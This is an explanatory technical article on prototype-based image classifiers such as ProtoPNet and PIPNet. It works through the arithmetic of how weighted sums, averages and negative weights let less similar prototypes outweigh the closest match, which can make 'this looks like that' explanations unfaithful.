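# Why the most similar prototypes need not determine the predicted class in prototype-based neural networks

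## How a prototype network turns similarities into a class

A prototype-based neural network classifies an input by comparing it with a set of learned examples, called prototypes, and computing a prediction from the results. Most such networks classify images. They are appealing because the comparisons also serve as an explanation. For example, next to the label "red-bellied woodpecker", the software can show a woodpecker's head from the training set that resembles the head in the new photograph. An ordinary deep network computes the same label using millions of numbers that people can't interpret.

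In most of these networks, the closest prototypes need not determine the class, although people who see such an explanation will tend to assume that they did. A further step turns the similarities into class scores, and the weights in that step can make less similar prototypes count for more than the closest match.

*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) describes the structure that nearly all the designs share. A *backbone*, usually a deep network pretrained on general images, turns the input into vectors. A *similarity function* compares those vectors with the prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. The *classification head* then turns the similarities into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

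### One photograph, step by step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, in *This Looks Like That*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Most later designs modify one part of it at a time.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that has since become the usual benchmark for prototype networks. Many of the species differ only in small details, such as a wing bar or the colour of a crown. Each photograph comes with a bounding box, an outline of the bird, the positions of its body parts and a list of attributes. As Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) point out in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, these annotations let researchers examine which parts of the bird matter to a classification. ProtoPNet learned from species labels alone,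 though Chen and colleagues used the bounding boxes to crop the photographs.

The backbone takes a photograph resized to 224 by 224 pixels and reduces it to a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each representing one region, or patch, of the picture. Each vector has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, and computes the squared distance from every prototype to each of the 49 patch vectors. It converts these distances into similarities and keeps only the highest one for each prototype. This leaves 2,000 numbers, each measuring how strongly a prototype matches its most similar patch. In one example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

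The head is a single linear layer. Write $s_j$ for the similarity of prototype $j$ and $w_{kj}$ for the weight that connects it to class $k$. Then

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j .$$

The product $w_{kj}s_j$ is the prototype's *contribution* to class $k$. The layer has no constant term, so a class's score comes entirely from prototypes. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

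Chen and colleagues print part of this calculation for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. Here are the rows they show for the correct species and for one rival:

| Class | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| *Total score* | | | *32.736* |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
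| | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| *Total score* | | | *16.886* |

The three contributions listed for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to 16.929, about half of its score. The rest comes from prototypes that the published figure leaves out. All six weights lie between 1.04 and 1.18, so sorting the rows by similarity or by contribution gives the same order. The formula allows the weights to vary more than this.

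### Where the weights come from

In the first of ProtoPNet's three training stages, Chen and colleagues hold the head fixed while the backbone and prototypes learn. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so a strong match with a cardinal prototype raises the cardinal's score and lowers the scores of the other 199 species.

A little algebra shows which rule these starting weights amount to. Let $S_k$ be the summed similarity of class $k$'s own ten prototypes and $S$ the sum over all 2,000. Then

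$$\text{score}_k = S_k - 0.5\,(S - S_k) = 1.5\,S_k - 0.5\,S .$$

Since $S$ is the same for every class, the network predicts the class with the largest *total* similarity. Even before any weights are tuned, this need not be the class of the single closest prototype.

Closeness to a prototype does affect the training loss. The cluster cost measures the distance between each training image's best-matching patch and the nearest prototype of its own class, and training shrinks that distance. A separation cost pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. Together they favour a space in which the closest prototype belongs to the right species. Chen and colleagues show photographs of a Florida jay and a cardinal for which the three nearest prototypes all belong to the right species, but two photographs are only an illustration. The loss applies only during training, and at prediction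 time the head has no term for closeness as such.

In the second stage, the researchers replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class. This lets people look at a prototype, because its numbers are now exactly those of a patch in a known photograph.

The third stage retrains only the head. It minimizes classification error plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of a weight, on the connections between prototypes and classes other than their own. Chen and colleagues wanted those connections to shrink from −0.5 to about zero, because they disliked reasoning of the form "this bird is of one species because it lacks the marks of another". This retraining produced the weights in the woodpecker table. The penalty does not apply to a prototype's weight for its own class, which can take whatever value lowers the error. It discourages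 negative weights for other classes but does not rule them out. *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), is misleading when it describes ProtoPNet's final weights as constrained to be positive, since the original paper has only the penalty.

### Ways of measuring similarity

ProtoPNet computes similarity from the distance $d$ between a prototype and a patch vector as

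$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the value finite when the match is perfect. The result falls towards zero as the distance grows. Its ceiling is $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 9.2 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001.

Other networks use other functions. Saralajew and colleagues tabulate thirteen earlier architectures, and most of the choices fall into four families:

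| Similarity | Formula | Range | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$ | 0 to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | ProtoPNet, ProtoPShare |
| Gaussian kernel | $\exp(-d^2/\sigma)$ | 0 to 1 | ProtoTree |
| Cosine | $\frac{z\cdot p}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$ | −1 to 1 | Deformable ProtoPNet, ProtoViT (in adapted forms) |
| Dot product | $z\cdot p$ | unbounded unless normalised | TesNet; PIPNet, after a softmax |

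Here $z$ is the patch vector, $p$ is the prototype, and the number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the Gaussian similarity falls with distance. Saralajew and colleagues also use a variant with distance instead of squared distance. PIPNet also differs from the other networks in that it stores no separate prototype vectors and takes its similarities directly from the channels of the backbone's output.

The choice of similarity function affects the size of the numbers that reach the head. Suppose two prototypes are at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, the logarithmic function gives them similarities of about 4.6 and 2.4, so the nearer prototype's similarity is almost twice as large before weighting. The Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ gives 0.99 and 0.90, so the farther prototype can contribute more to a class score if its weight is just ten per cent larger.

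The choice of function matters less for which prototype is closest, because both functions decrease steadily with distance and so rank the prototypes identically for a given photograph. Cosine similarity gives the same ranking if all vectors have length one, since then $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. The rankings can differ when each prototype has its own $\sigma$, as in the network that Saralajew and colleagues propose, because a distant prototype with a wide kernel can have a higher similarity than a near one with a narrow kernel. From here on, "closest prototype" means the prototype with the highest similarity, whichever function is used.

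ProtoPool, a network in which classes share prototypes, scores each prototype by its highest similarity to any patch minus its average similarity across all patches. A prototype that matches every part of the picture equally well, as a patch of plain sky might, therefore scores near zero.

### The older rule, under which the closest prototype decides

Classification by prototypes is much older than deep learning. Teuvo Kohonen developed learning vector quantization (LVQ) in 1988, and in it each prototype $p_j$ carries a class label $c_j$. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, write its decision as a winner-takes-all rule:

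$$j^* = \arg\min_j d(x, p_j), \qquad \text{class}(x) = c_{j^*} .$$

The nearest-prototype rule gives an input $x$ the label of the prototype closest to it. This divides the input space into cells, one around each prototype, and every point in a cell gets that prototype's class.

*Prototype-based classifiers in the presence of concept drift* (2019) describes the basic training algorithm, LVQ1, in which each training example also moves only the winning prototype. The prototype moves towards the example if their labels agree and away from it if they differ.

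With this rule, "it is a woodpecker because it most resembles this woodpecker" is a complete account of the decision. The network assigns the class of the nearest prototype directly, without applying weights to the similarities. Deleting or moving all the other prototypes would therefore leave the output unchanged, as long as none of them came nearer to the input than that prototype.

Classical LVQ places its prototypes in the space of raw inputs, which works badly for complex images and takes a lot of memory. Saralajew and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, calculate that one prototype per class for ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, would need 150 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the common deep network ResNet50. Classical LVQ was also less accurate than deep networks. Putting a backbone in front of the prototypes was a way around both problems, and it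 did not in itself require a new decision rule, since some deep networks keep winner-takes-all. However, ProtoPNet and most of its successors replaced that rule with a linear layer.

### What a linear layer over similarities is

That layer has an ancestry of its own, in the radial basis function (RBF) network. Broomhead and Lowe (1988) proposed it in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks* as a way to fit a smooth surface through scattered data points. The method places a bump or some other function of distance, $\phi$, around each of a set of centres $y_j$, and adds them up. In the notation of Lowe (2015), whose *Radial Basis Function Networks* looks back on the idea, the $k$-th output is

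$$s_k(x) = \sum_j \lambda_{jk}\,\phi(\lVert x - y_j\rVert),$$

plus an optional constant. The coefficients $\lambda_{jk}$ are whatever numbers make the surface fit the data, and standard linear algebra finds them directly once the centres stand still.

ProtoPNet's class score has the same form, with the prototypes as centres, the weights as coefficients, and the logarithmic similarity as $\phi$. Taking the best match over the patches preserves this form because $\phi$ falls with distance, so the highest similarity is $\phi$ of the distance to the nearest patch. The label fits networks that use dot products less exactly, since a dot product also depends on the lengths of the vectors, but their heads still compute a weighted sum of similarities.

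In an RBF network, the nearest centre is not expected to determine the output. The centres carry no class labels, and a distant centre can have a large coefficient if that helps fit the data. In LVQ, by contrast, the most similar prototype determines the class by definition. Deep prototype networks inherited the "this looks like that" interpretation from such classifiers, but they compute the class in a way that does not guarantee it. Saralajew and colleagues identify this as the point where the interpretation goes wrong, because the weights are free, a high score has no fixed meaning, and the most similar prototypes need not contribute most. The problem follows from the formula alone, so it applies whatever backbone is used.

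### Faithful explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model used to compute its output. An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful. For example, a picture of a similar woodpecker may convince an ornithologist even if it had little effect on the score.

Chen and colleagues made faithfulness part of the case for ProtoPNet. Many explanation methods probe a trained network and infer how it reached its output, so their explanations can differ from what the network computed. ProtoPNet's similarities are part of the computation itself. The claim of faithfulness is correct for the full scoring sheet, because the similarities, weights and contributions of all the prototypes make up the head's calculation. A shorter explanation that shows only the best-matching prototypes omits how the head used their similarities. Whether those prototypes agree with the head's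 prediction depends on the weights.

The question here is whether the head uses the similarities in the way the explanation suggests. Researchers have said far more about whether the similarities match what people see, which is a separate question. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses that question by adding further explanation to ProtoPNet's prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues report a clear gap between human and model judgements of similarity, but even if a network closed that gap completely, a weak match could still affect its prediction more than a strong one.

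Researchers seldom test faithfulness of either sort. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging, where a misleading explanation could affect a patient's care. Of these, 26 offer explicit explanations by parts or by cases, and four check whether the explanations are faithful.

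## How a weighted sum or an average can overrule the closest match

A *reversal* occurs when the closest prototype belongs to one class but the network predicts another. A linear head can cause this by giving a weaker match a larger weight, by adding up many moderate matches, or by subtracting a match with another class's prototype from the score of the class that matched best.

Most prototype networks have a head of this kind. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 models, nine of which end in a fully connected layer, the same weighted sum ProtoPNet uses. The other five use a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour rule, a likelihood or a combination of separate branches. Researchers still build new networks with weighted sums, such as the one in *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification*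 (2026), which uses non-negative weights and no constant term.

### Unequal weights

Take two classes with one prototype each. Class A's prototype has similarity $s_1$ and weight $w_1$, class B's has $s_2$ and $w_2$, and A's is the closer match, so $s_1 > s_2 > 0$. With positive weights, class B gets the higher score when $w_2 s_2 > w_1 s_1$, or

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} > \frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

For the class with the less similar prototype to score higher, the weights have to differ by a larger factor than the similarities. Suppose class A's prototype has similarity 0.9 and weight 1, while class B's has similarity 0.5 and weight 2. The weights differ by a factor of 2 and the similarities by a factor of 1.8, so B scores higher, 1.0 to 0.9.

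A much smaller difference in weight is enough when the similarities are close. If A's similarity is 0.90 and B's is 0.88, B needs a weight only 2.3 per cent larger than A's to contribute more to the sum. Related bird species often look alike, so such near-ties should not be rare on a benchmark like CUB-200-2011.

In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, the closest match was not at risk of being overruled, because the six published weights are nearly equal and that match was 2.65 times as strong as the rival class's best match.

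However, training can reduce the loss by enlarging the weights. With two classes, the usual classification loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct class's lead in score. A lead of 1 gives a loss of 0.31. Doubling every weight doubles the lead and cuts the loss to 0.13, although no similarity has changed. A class whose prototypes match only weakly, even on its own photographs, can reach the same lead through larger weights. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) explains that PIPNet's similarities cannot exceed 1, whereas its weights cannot be negative but have no upper limit. Saralajew and colleagues found average weights of 14.1 for one species of jay and 8.7 for another in a trained PIPNet.

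### Many weak matches

Making all the weights equal removes that problem but still allows reversals. Give each class three prototypes with a weight of 1:

| | Similarities | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| Class B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

Class A has by far the closest prototype but loses on both counts. PixPNet, the network in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023), uses the plain sum, scoring each class by adding the similarities of that class's own prototypes. Its head has no trained weights, so it can't overemphasize a weak match or subtract from one class's score because of another, but the class with the closest prototype can still lose, as in the table.

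Averaging, which a few networks use, gives the same winner as summing when every class has the same number of prototypes, because it divides every score by the same number. What it does to a single strong match is easiest to see in general form. Let class A have one match of strength $s$ and $N-1$ poor matches of strength $b$, and let all $N$ of class B's matches have strength $m$. Class B has the higher average when

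$$m > b + \frac{s-b}{N}.$$

Averaging divides the strong match's advantage over the poor ones, $s-b$, by the number of prototypes in the class. With ten prototypes per class, $s = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the class with the strong match averages 0.18. A class with ten matches of 0.19, which most people would call no match at all, would therefore beat it. The dilution gets worse as a class gains prototypes.

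Sums and averages can give different predictions when classes have different numbers of prototypes, as they can after pruning. If class A has a single prototype with similarity 0.9 and B has three at 0.5, B wins by sum (1.5 to 0.9) and A wins by average (0.9 to 0.5). If A has matches of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and B has a single match of 0.5, A wins by sum (1.1 to 0.5) and B by average (0.5 to 0.37). So a sum favours classes with more prototypes, and an average lowers a class's score for each prototype that matches poorly.

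PIPNet limits the accumulation of weak matches in a different way. It applies a softmax across prototypes at each patch, so that each patch's similarities to all the prototypes add up to 1. As Soria and colleagues describe it, a strong match to one prototype leaves less similarity for the rest. If a patch has a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype, its similarities to all the others add up to only 0.1. But this limit applies to each patch separately, so the many patches in a photograph can each supply a moderate match to a different prototype of the same class.

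### Negative weights

The third kind of reversal needs a third class. Let classes A, B and C have one prototype each, with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The prototypes of A and B each have a weight of 1 for their own class and 0 for the others. C's prototype has a weight of 0.5 for C and −1 for A. The contributions are then:

| Prototype | Similarity | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
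| A's | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B's | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C's | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| *Score* | | *0.1* | *0.5* | *0.4* |

Class B wins even though its prototype is the weakest match of the three. This happens because C's prototype lowers A's score by 0.8. It adds nothing to B's score, so a list of the contributions to B would omit it. Its effect does appear in its *margin contribution*, which is a prototype's contribution to the predicted class minus its contribution to a rival. When B is compared with A, the margin contributions are $0-(-0.8) = 0.8$ from C's prototype, 0.5 from B's and −0.9 from A's. They add up to 0.4, which is B's lead over A.

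Reversals of this type come from unequal negative weights, which the final retraining of the head can create. ProtoPNet's starting weights of −0.5 are all equal, so they leave the class with the largest total similarity in front. The retraining's L1 penalty shrinks the weights between classes, but a ProtoPNet for 200 bird species has 1,990 of them for each species. Soria and colleagues describe every prototype in such a head as slightly influencing every class, and these influences can add up. Suppose one species has an average weight of −0.01 on the prototypes of all other species, a rival has weights of exactly zero there, and those prototypes have an average similarity of 1. The first species then loses 19.9 points, which is more than the 15.85 by which the red-bellied woodpecker beat its rival.

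Cosine similarity can be negative, so the class with the closest match can lose even when no weight is negative. If every weight is 1, and class A has similarities of 0.9, −0.3 and −0.3 while class B has 0.4, 0 and 0, then A scores 0.3 and B wins with 0.4. Strongly negative values are rare in networks that take the best match over many patches, because one mildly similar patch raises the maximum, but they are possible.

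### Why the scores of two classes are not on one scale

A small example shows why Saralajew and colleagues call the scores of an unconstrained head "unbounded and incomparable". Suppose similarities lie between 0 and 1, and each class has one prototype. Class A has a weight of 1 and a similarity of 0.9, so it scores 0.9 out of a possible 1. Class B has a weight of 3 and a similarity of 0.4, so it scores 1.2 out of a possible 3. The network predicts B, although A has reached 90 per cent of its highest possible score and B only 40 per cent. B's 1.2 comes from a poor match, yet A couldn't score that much even with a perfect one. If training doubled B's weight, B's score would rise to 2.4 for the same photograph, with no change in similarity.

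A single weight is also hard to interpret on its own, because only the differences between a prototype's weights for different classes affect the prediction. Adding the same number $c$ to a prototype's weights for all classes raises every class's score by $c$ times that prototype's similarity. The differences between the scores do not change, so neither do the softmax probabilities.

In the example with three classes, adding 1 to each of the weights of C's prototype makes them 0 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C. The scores are then 0.9 for A, 1.3 for B and 1.2 for C. Class B still wins by the same margin, despite having the weakest match, and the head no longer contains a negative weight. Instead of lowering A's score, C's prototype now adds more to the scores of B and C. Banning negative weights therefore does not by itself prevent this kind of reversal if a prototype can have weights for several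 classes, but it does if each prototype counts only towards its own class, as in PixPNet.

### How the similarity function changes the arithmetic

These examples take the similarities as given, so they don't show the effect of the similarity function. Suppose one class has a prototype at a squared distance of 0.01 from the input and no other significant matches, while a rival class has several prototypes at a squared distance of 1. If all weights are 1, the number of farther prototypes needed to outweigh the near one depends on how the similarity function converts distance into similarity.

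| Similarity function | Near prototype | Each farther prototype | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | 4.61 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Gaussian, $\exp(-d^2)$ | 0.99 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Gaussian, $\exp(-d^2/0.2)$ | 0.95 | 0.007 | 142 |
| Cosine, vectors of length one | 0.995 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Logarithm of cosine distance, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | 5.28 | 1.10 | 5 |

The last row uses PixPNet's function, $\log\left(\frac{1}{d_{\cos}+\varepsilon}+1\right)$, where $d_{\cos}$ is one minus the cosine similarity. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, which is more than enough for seven moderate matches.

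ProtoPNet's logarithm helps a close match outweigh moderate ones because it rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), which introduced ProtoPool, treats $\varepsilon$ only as a guard against numerical instability, but the constant also limits how many moderate matches a close one can outweigh. Without $\varepsilon$, a sufficiently close match could outweigh any fixed number of them. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, fourteen prototypes at a squared distance of 1 outweigh even a perfect match.

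The two Gaussian rows differ only in width, and the number needed goes from 3 to 142, so the width matters more than the choice between a Gaussian and a logarithm. But narrow kernels can stop prototypes from learning. This happened when Saralajew and colleagues let each prototype learn its own width and some widths became too small.

If prototypes have different widths, equal weights in the head do not give them equal influence. Li and colleagues use the probability density as the similarity for Gaussian prototypes, and this density peaks higher when the Gaussian is narrower. In one dimension, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 peaks at 3.99, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 peaks at 0.80. Before weighting, a perfect match with the narrow prototype therefore counts five times as much as a perfect match with the wide one, and this ratio grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

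Designers have been choosing the similarity function for accuracy. Moffett, Willard and colleagues report in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that cosine similarity gave better accuracy than distance-based similarity in five architectures, including ProtoPNet. People in a user study also judged the prototypes from cosine models to be more similar, by three to two. In the bird results in *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026), ProtoPNet's accuracy rose from 69.2 to 78.6 per cent with one backbone, from 84.5 to 86.5 with another and from 69.2 to 73.4 with a third.

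Switching to cosine similarity has opposing effects on reversals. Plain cosine similarity gives a near-perfect match only about twice the value of a moderate one, so fewer moderate matches are needed to overrule it. But the cosine models also ended up with about four or five prototypes per species, compared with eight to eleven before, so they have fewer weak matches to add up. The switch both drops the logarithm and scales all vectors to length one. In the appendix, a version that scaled the vectors but kept the logarithm came within one percentage point of cosine's accuracy in all but one case. Most of the gain in accuracy was therefore possible while keeping the steep function that favours close matches.

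### When the closest prototype must win

Some heads that combine many prototypes do guarantee that the closest one decides, provided that its lead is large enough. Suppose each class has $N$ prototypes and its score is

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_{j \in k} e^{\beta s_j},$$

where the sum runs over the prototypes of class $k$, and the positive number $\beta$ controls how sharply the score favours high similarities. Let the closest prototype belong to class A and have similarity $s^*$, and let every prototype of every *other* class have a similarity of at most $s^*-\Delta$. The closest prototype alone gives class A a score of at least $e^{\beta s^*}$, since A's other prototypes can only add to it. A rival does best when all $N$ of its prototypes sit exactly at the limit, which gives it at most $N e^{\beta(s^*-\Delta)}$. Class A is therefore certain to win if $e^{\beta s^*} > N e^{\beta(s^*-\Delta)}$,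 or

$$\beta\Delta > \ln N .$$

With ten prototypes per class and a lead of 0.2, $\beta$ must exceed $\ln 10/0.2$, or about 11.5. With a thousand prototypes per class, a hundred times as many, this threshold only triples, to about 34.5.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example, class A has similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and the other class has three of 0.5, so the lead is 0.4 and the guarantee starts at $\beta = 2.75$. But class A already wins from about $\beta = 1.7$, because its two poor matches add a little to its score, which the worst-case calculation leaves out.

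A plain sum gives a much weaker guarantee. With ten prototypes per class, equal weights and a closest similarity of 0.9, class A is certain to win only if every rival similarity is below 0.09. That requires a lead of more than 0.81, so a lead of 0.2 is not enough. The exponential gives a stronger guarantee because it turns a fixed lead in similarity into a fixed ratio between contributions. A sum of Gaussian similarities also has this property, with $-d^2$ in place of $s$ and $1/\sigma$ in place of $\beta$. The class of the closest prototype is then certain to win if every rival's squared distance is larger by more than $\sigma\ln N$. With $\sigma = 1$, a gap of 0.99 guarantees a win against two rival prototypes but not against three, which agrees with the table.

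Several published models have scores of this form. Tang and Zhao (2026), in *T-DuMpRa*, classify photographs of skin lesions with an ordinary classifier and a second branch that compares the image with several prototypes per class. The second branch scores a class as $\log\sum_k \exp(\kappa s_k)$. The logarithm does not change which class scores highest, so the condition applies with $\kappa$ as $\beta$. They call the formula a smooth approximation to taking the maximum. After division by $\kappa$, the score exceeds the highest similarity by at most $\ln N/\kappa$. The guarantee covers only this branch, since the system uses it only when the ordinary classifier is unsure and then mixes the two results.

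Day, Viñas and colleagues (2021), in *Attentional Meta-learners for Few-shot Polythetic Classification*, study classifiers that compare an input with every stored example and add up the examples' labels, each with a weight that grows exponentially with similarity. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply the weights grow. At $\beta = 0$ all examples count equally, and the output is the share of each class among them. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the classifier approaches the nearest-neighbour rule, in which the closest example alone determines the class.

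Weights inside the sum weaken the guarantee. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a model that multiplies each exponential by a weight before adding. If $w^*$ is the closest prototype's weight and $W$ is the total weight of the rival class's prototypes, the same derivation gives

$$\beta\Delta > \ln\frac{W}{w^*}.$$

If each class's weights sum to one and the closest prototype has a weight of 0.05, a lead of 0.2 requires $\beta$ to be above 15. If the weights are unbounded, so is the right-hand side, and no fixed $\beta$ guarantees that a given lead will decide the predicted class.

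### Whether a reversal is a mistake

A reversal makes the explanation "the network chose this class because the photograph looks most like this prototype" false, but the prediction can still be correct. Chen and colleagues never intended the single best match to determine the class. Their abstract describes "mounting evidence" for each class, and they designed ProtoPNet to combine evidence from the head, the wing and other parts because bird-watchers do.

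There is a sound statistical case for combining evidence from several matches. Suppose three independent features of a bird each favour species B by odds of 3 to 1, and one other feature favours species A by 10 to 1. The three together favour B by 27 to 1, which outweighs the 10 to 1 for A, so B is the better answer even though the strongest single piece of evidence favours A. Day and colleagues illustrate how the closest match can mislead with a classifier that might place a zebra with the big cats because its stripes match those of a tiger among the stored examples. They also model how pooling helps when some features of the examples are irrelevant and vary at random. In their model, the random variation in the classifier's output, relative to its average, falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples that show each relevant pattern, so four times as many examples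 cut it in half.

Tang and Zhao similarly argue that pooling makes their skin-lesion classifier more robust when the evidence for a class is spread over several prototypes. Across five backbones, their full system improved results by 0.21 to 0.68 per cent on one set of images and by 0.44 to 2.69 per cent on another. Those gains reflect the whole system, including its training method and its rule for consulting the prototypes, so they are weak evidence for the effect of pooling alone.

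The argument from odds holds only if the prototypes are independent, and often they are not. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, the three prototypes closest to a photograph of a Florida jay are all wings, and the three closest to a cardinal are all heads. Three similar wing prototypes are more like one piece of evidence counted three times than three separate pieces. If the features that favour species B by 3 to 1 are really one feature, the combined odds for B are still 3 to 1, and species A should win.

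Unequal weights can correct for duplicated prototypes. If three redundant prototypes show the wing and only one shows the head, a trained classification layer can give each wing prototype a third of the head prototype's weight, so that the wing is not counted three times. An equal-weight sum or average cannot do this. But unequal weights can also let the layer overrule the closest match for no good reason, and the size of a weight is not enough to tell which has happened.

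## Trained image classifiers whose weights overrode the best match

Saralajew and colleagues found reversals in a PIPNet trained to classify bird photographs from the CUB-200-2011 set. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues introduced this design, the patch-based intuitive prototypes network, in *PIP-Net* (2023). Its head is simpler than ProtoPNet's, with few weights and no negative ones, so the reversals are easier to trace.

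### How PIPNet scores a photograph

In its more accurate version, PIPNet's backbone turns a photograph into a grid of 26 by 26 patches, with 768 numbers for each patch, one for each prototype. A softmax turns each patch's numbers into similarities that add up to 1, and the network then keeps each prototype's highest similarity over all patches. Nauta and colleagues call this a presence score because they want it to indicate whether a certain part, such as a kind of beak, is in the picture.

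The head computes a weighted sum, as ProtoPNet's does, but training pushes most of the weights to zero, including 99.3 per cent of them on the bird photographs. Each species there has about five non-zero weights, and each prototype still in use counts towards about two species. In an average photograph, ten of these prototypes have a similarity above 0.1, but only four of them have a non-zero weight for the predicted species, and the other six count only towards other species.

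Nauta and colleagues wanted similarities close to either 0 or 1. Before the network learns any species labels, they show it two altered versions of each photograph and train it to match each patch to the same prototype in both. The loss for a patch is the negative logarithm of the dot product of its two sets of similarities, which reaches zero only when the patch has a similarity of 1 to the same prototype both times. If training achieved this everywhere, all the prototypes present in a photograph would be tied at 1. Unequal weights can therefore override a closer match only where the similarities are not all 0 or 1.

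The training formula also favours large weights. Let $S_k$ be the score of species $k$. During training, the network uses $\log(S_k^2+1)$ in place of $S_k$ before applying the softmax that produces probabilities. The logarithm and the exponential in the softmax cancel, which gives

$$P_k = \frac{S_k^2+1}{\sum_j (S_j^2+1)} .$$

If the other 199 species all score zero, the correct species needs a score of about 14 for a probability of 50 per cent and about 60 for 95 per cent. Since no similarity exceeds 1, a species with four prototypes needs an average weight of at least 15 to reach 60, and a species with seven needs at least 8.6.

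### The two jays

This calculation matters for the first piece of evidence from Saralajew and colleagues, which is that the average weight is 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. They infer that PIPNet overemphasizes small similarities. They also plot the weights of a range of species and find that the distributions differ widely.

The average weights differ between species, so the same similarity adds more to one species' score than to another's. At those averages, a blue jay prototype with a similarity of 0.62 adds as much to the blue jay's score as a perfect match with a green jay prototype adds to the green jay's. Nauta and colleagues' method for detecting unfamiliar images allows for such differences by setting a separate score threshold for each class. But when the network chooses a species, it compares the raw scores.

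The averages are weaker evidence that PIPNet inflates *small* similarities. They are close to what the training formula would produce if the blue jay had four prototypes and the green jay seven, and every prototype matched perfectly on photographs of its own species. A high average weight can make up for weak matches, which would fit the inference, but it can also make up for a small number of prototypes, which would not. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many non-zero weights each jay has and how strongly its prototypes match its own photographs.

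### The tanagers

Weights can cause errors even when they only make up for a small number of prototypes, as an example from Saralajew and colleagues helps to show. Scarlet and summer tanagers have similarly coloured heads but differently coloured wings. PIPNet misclassified a photograph because a prototype common to both species counted more towards the scarlet tanager. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the error to the combination of unbalanced weights and sparsity, which leaves few prototypes to tell the species apart.

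Here is one way this could happen, with invented numbers. Suppose the scarlet tanager has three prototypes with a weight of 20 each, the summer tanager has six with a weight of 10 each, and both species use the same head prototype. A photograph that clearly shows every part of either bird gives the right species a score of 60. If leaves hide a summer tanager's wings and body, only the head matches, and the scarlet tanager scores 20 while the summer tanager scores 10, although the head fits both equally well.

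The tanager case differs from the reversals described earlier, in which a distant match outweighed a closer one. Here the shared prototype may well have been the closest, but the weights made it evidence for one species even though the feature can't distinguish between them.

Saralajew and colleagues suggest that there would probably have been a tie if each species' weights had been probabilities. That would happen if the head had the same share of each species' total weight, but in the invented example, dividing each species' weights by their total gives the head a weight of 1/3 for the scarlet tanager and 1/6 for the summer tanager, so the scarlet tanager still wins by 2 to 1.

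### The crow and the raven

In the clearest reversal, PIPNet classified a photograph of a fish crow as a common raven. Ravens have hooked beaks and areas of larger feathers, while crows have straighter, more streamlined beaks and small feathers. The most similar prototype, which Saralajew and colleagues label "feather", correctly supported the crow class. A less similar prototype, labeled "hook-like beak", supported the raven class and had a larger weight. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the error to this difference in weight.

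As in the simplest reversal, the weights here differ by a larger factor than the similarities. The case shows that this can happen when a network trained in the ordinary way classifies a photograph from the standard benchmark. Each species has about five non-zero weights, so whether the beak's weight was enough to decide the outcome depends on the other terms in the sum. This could be tested directly by lowering the beak's weight to that of the feather, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the prediction changes to crow.

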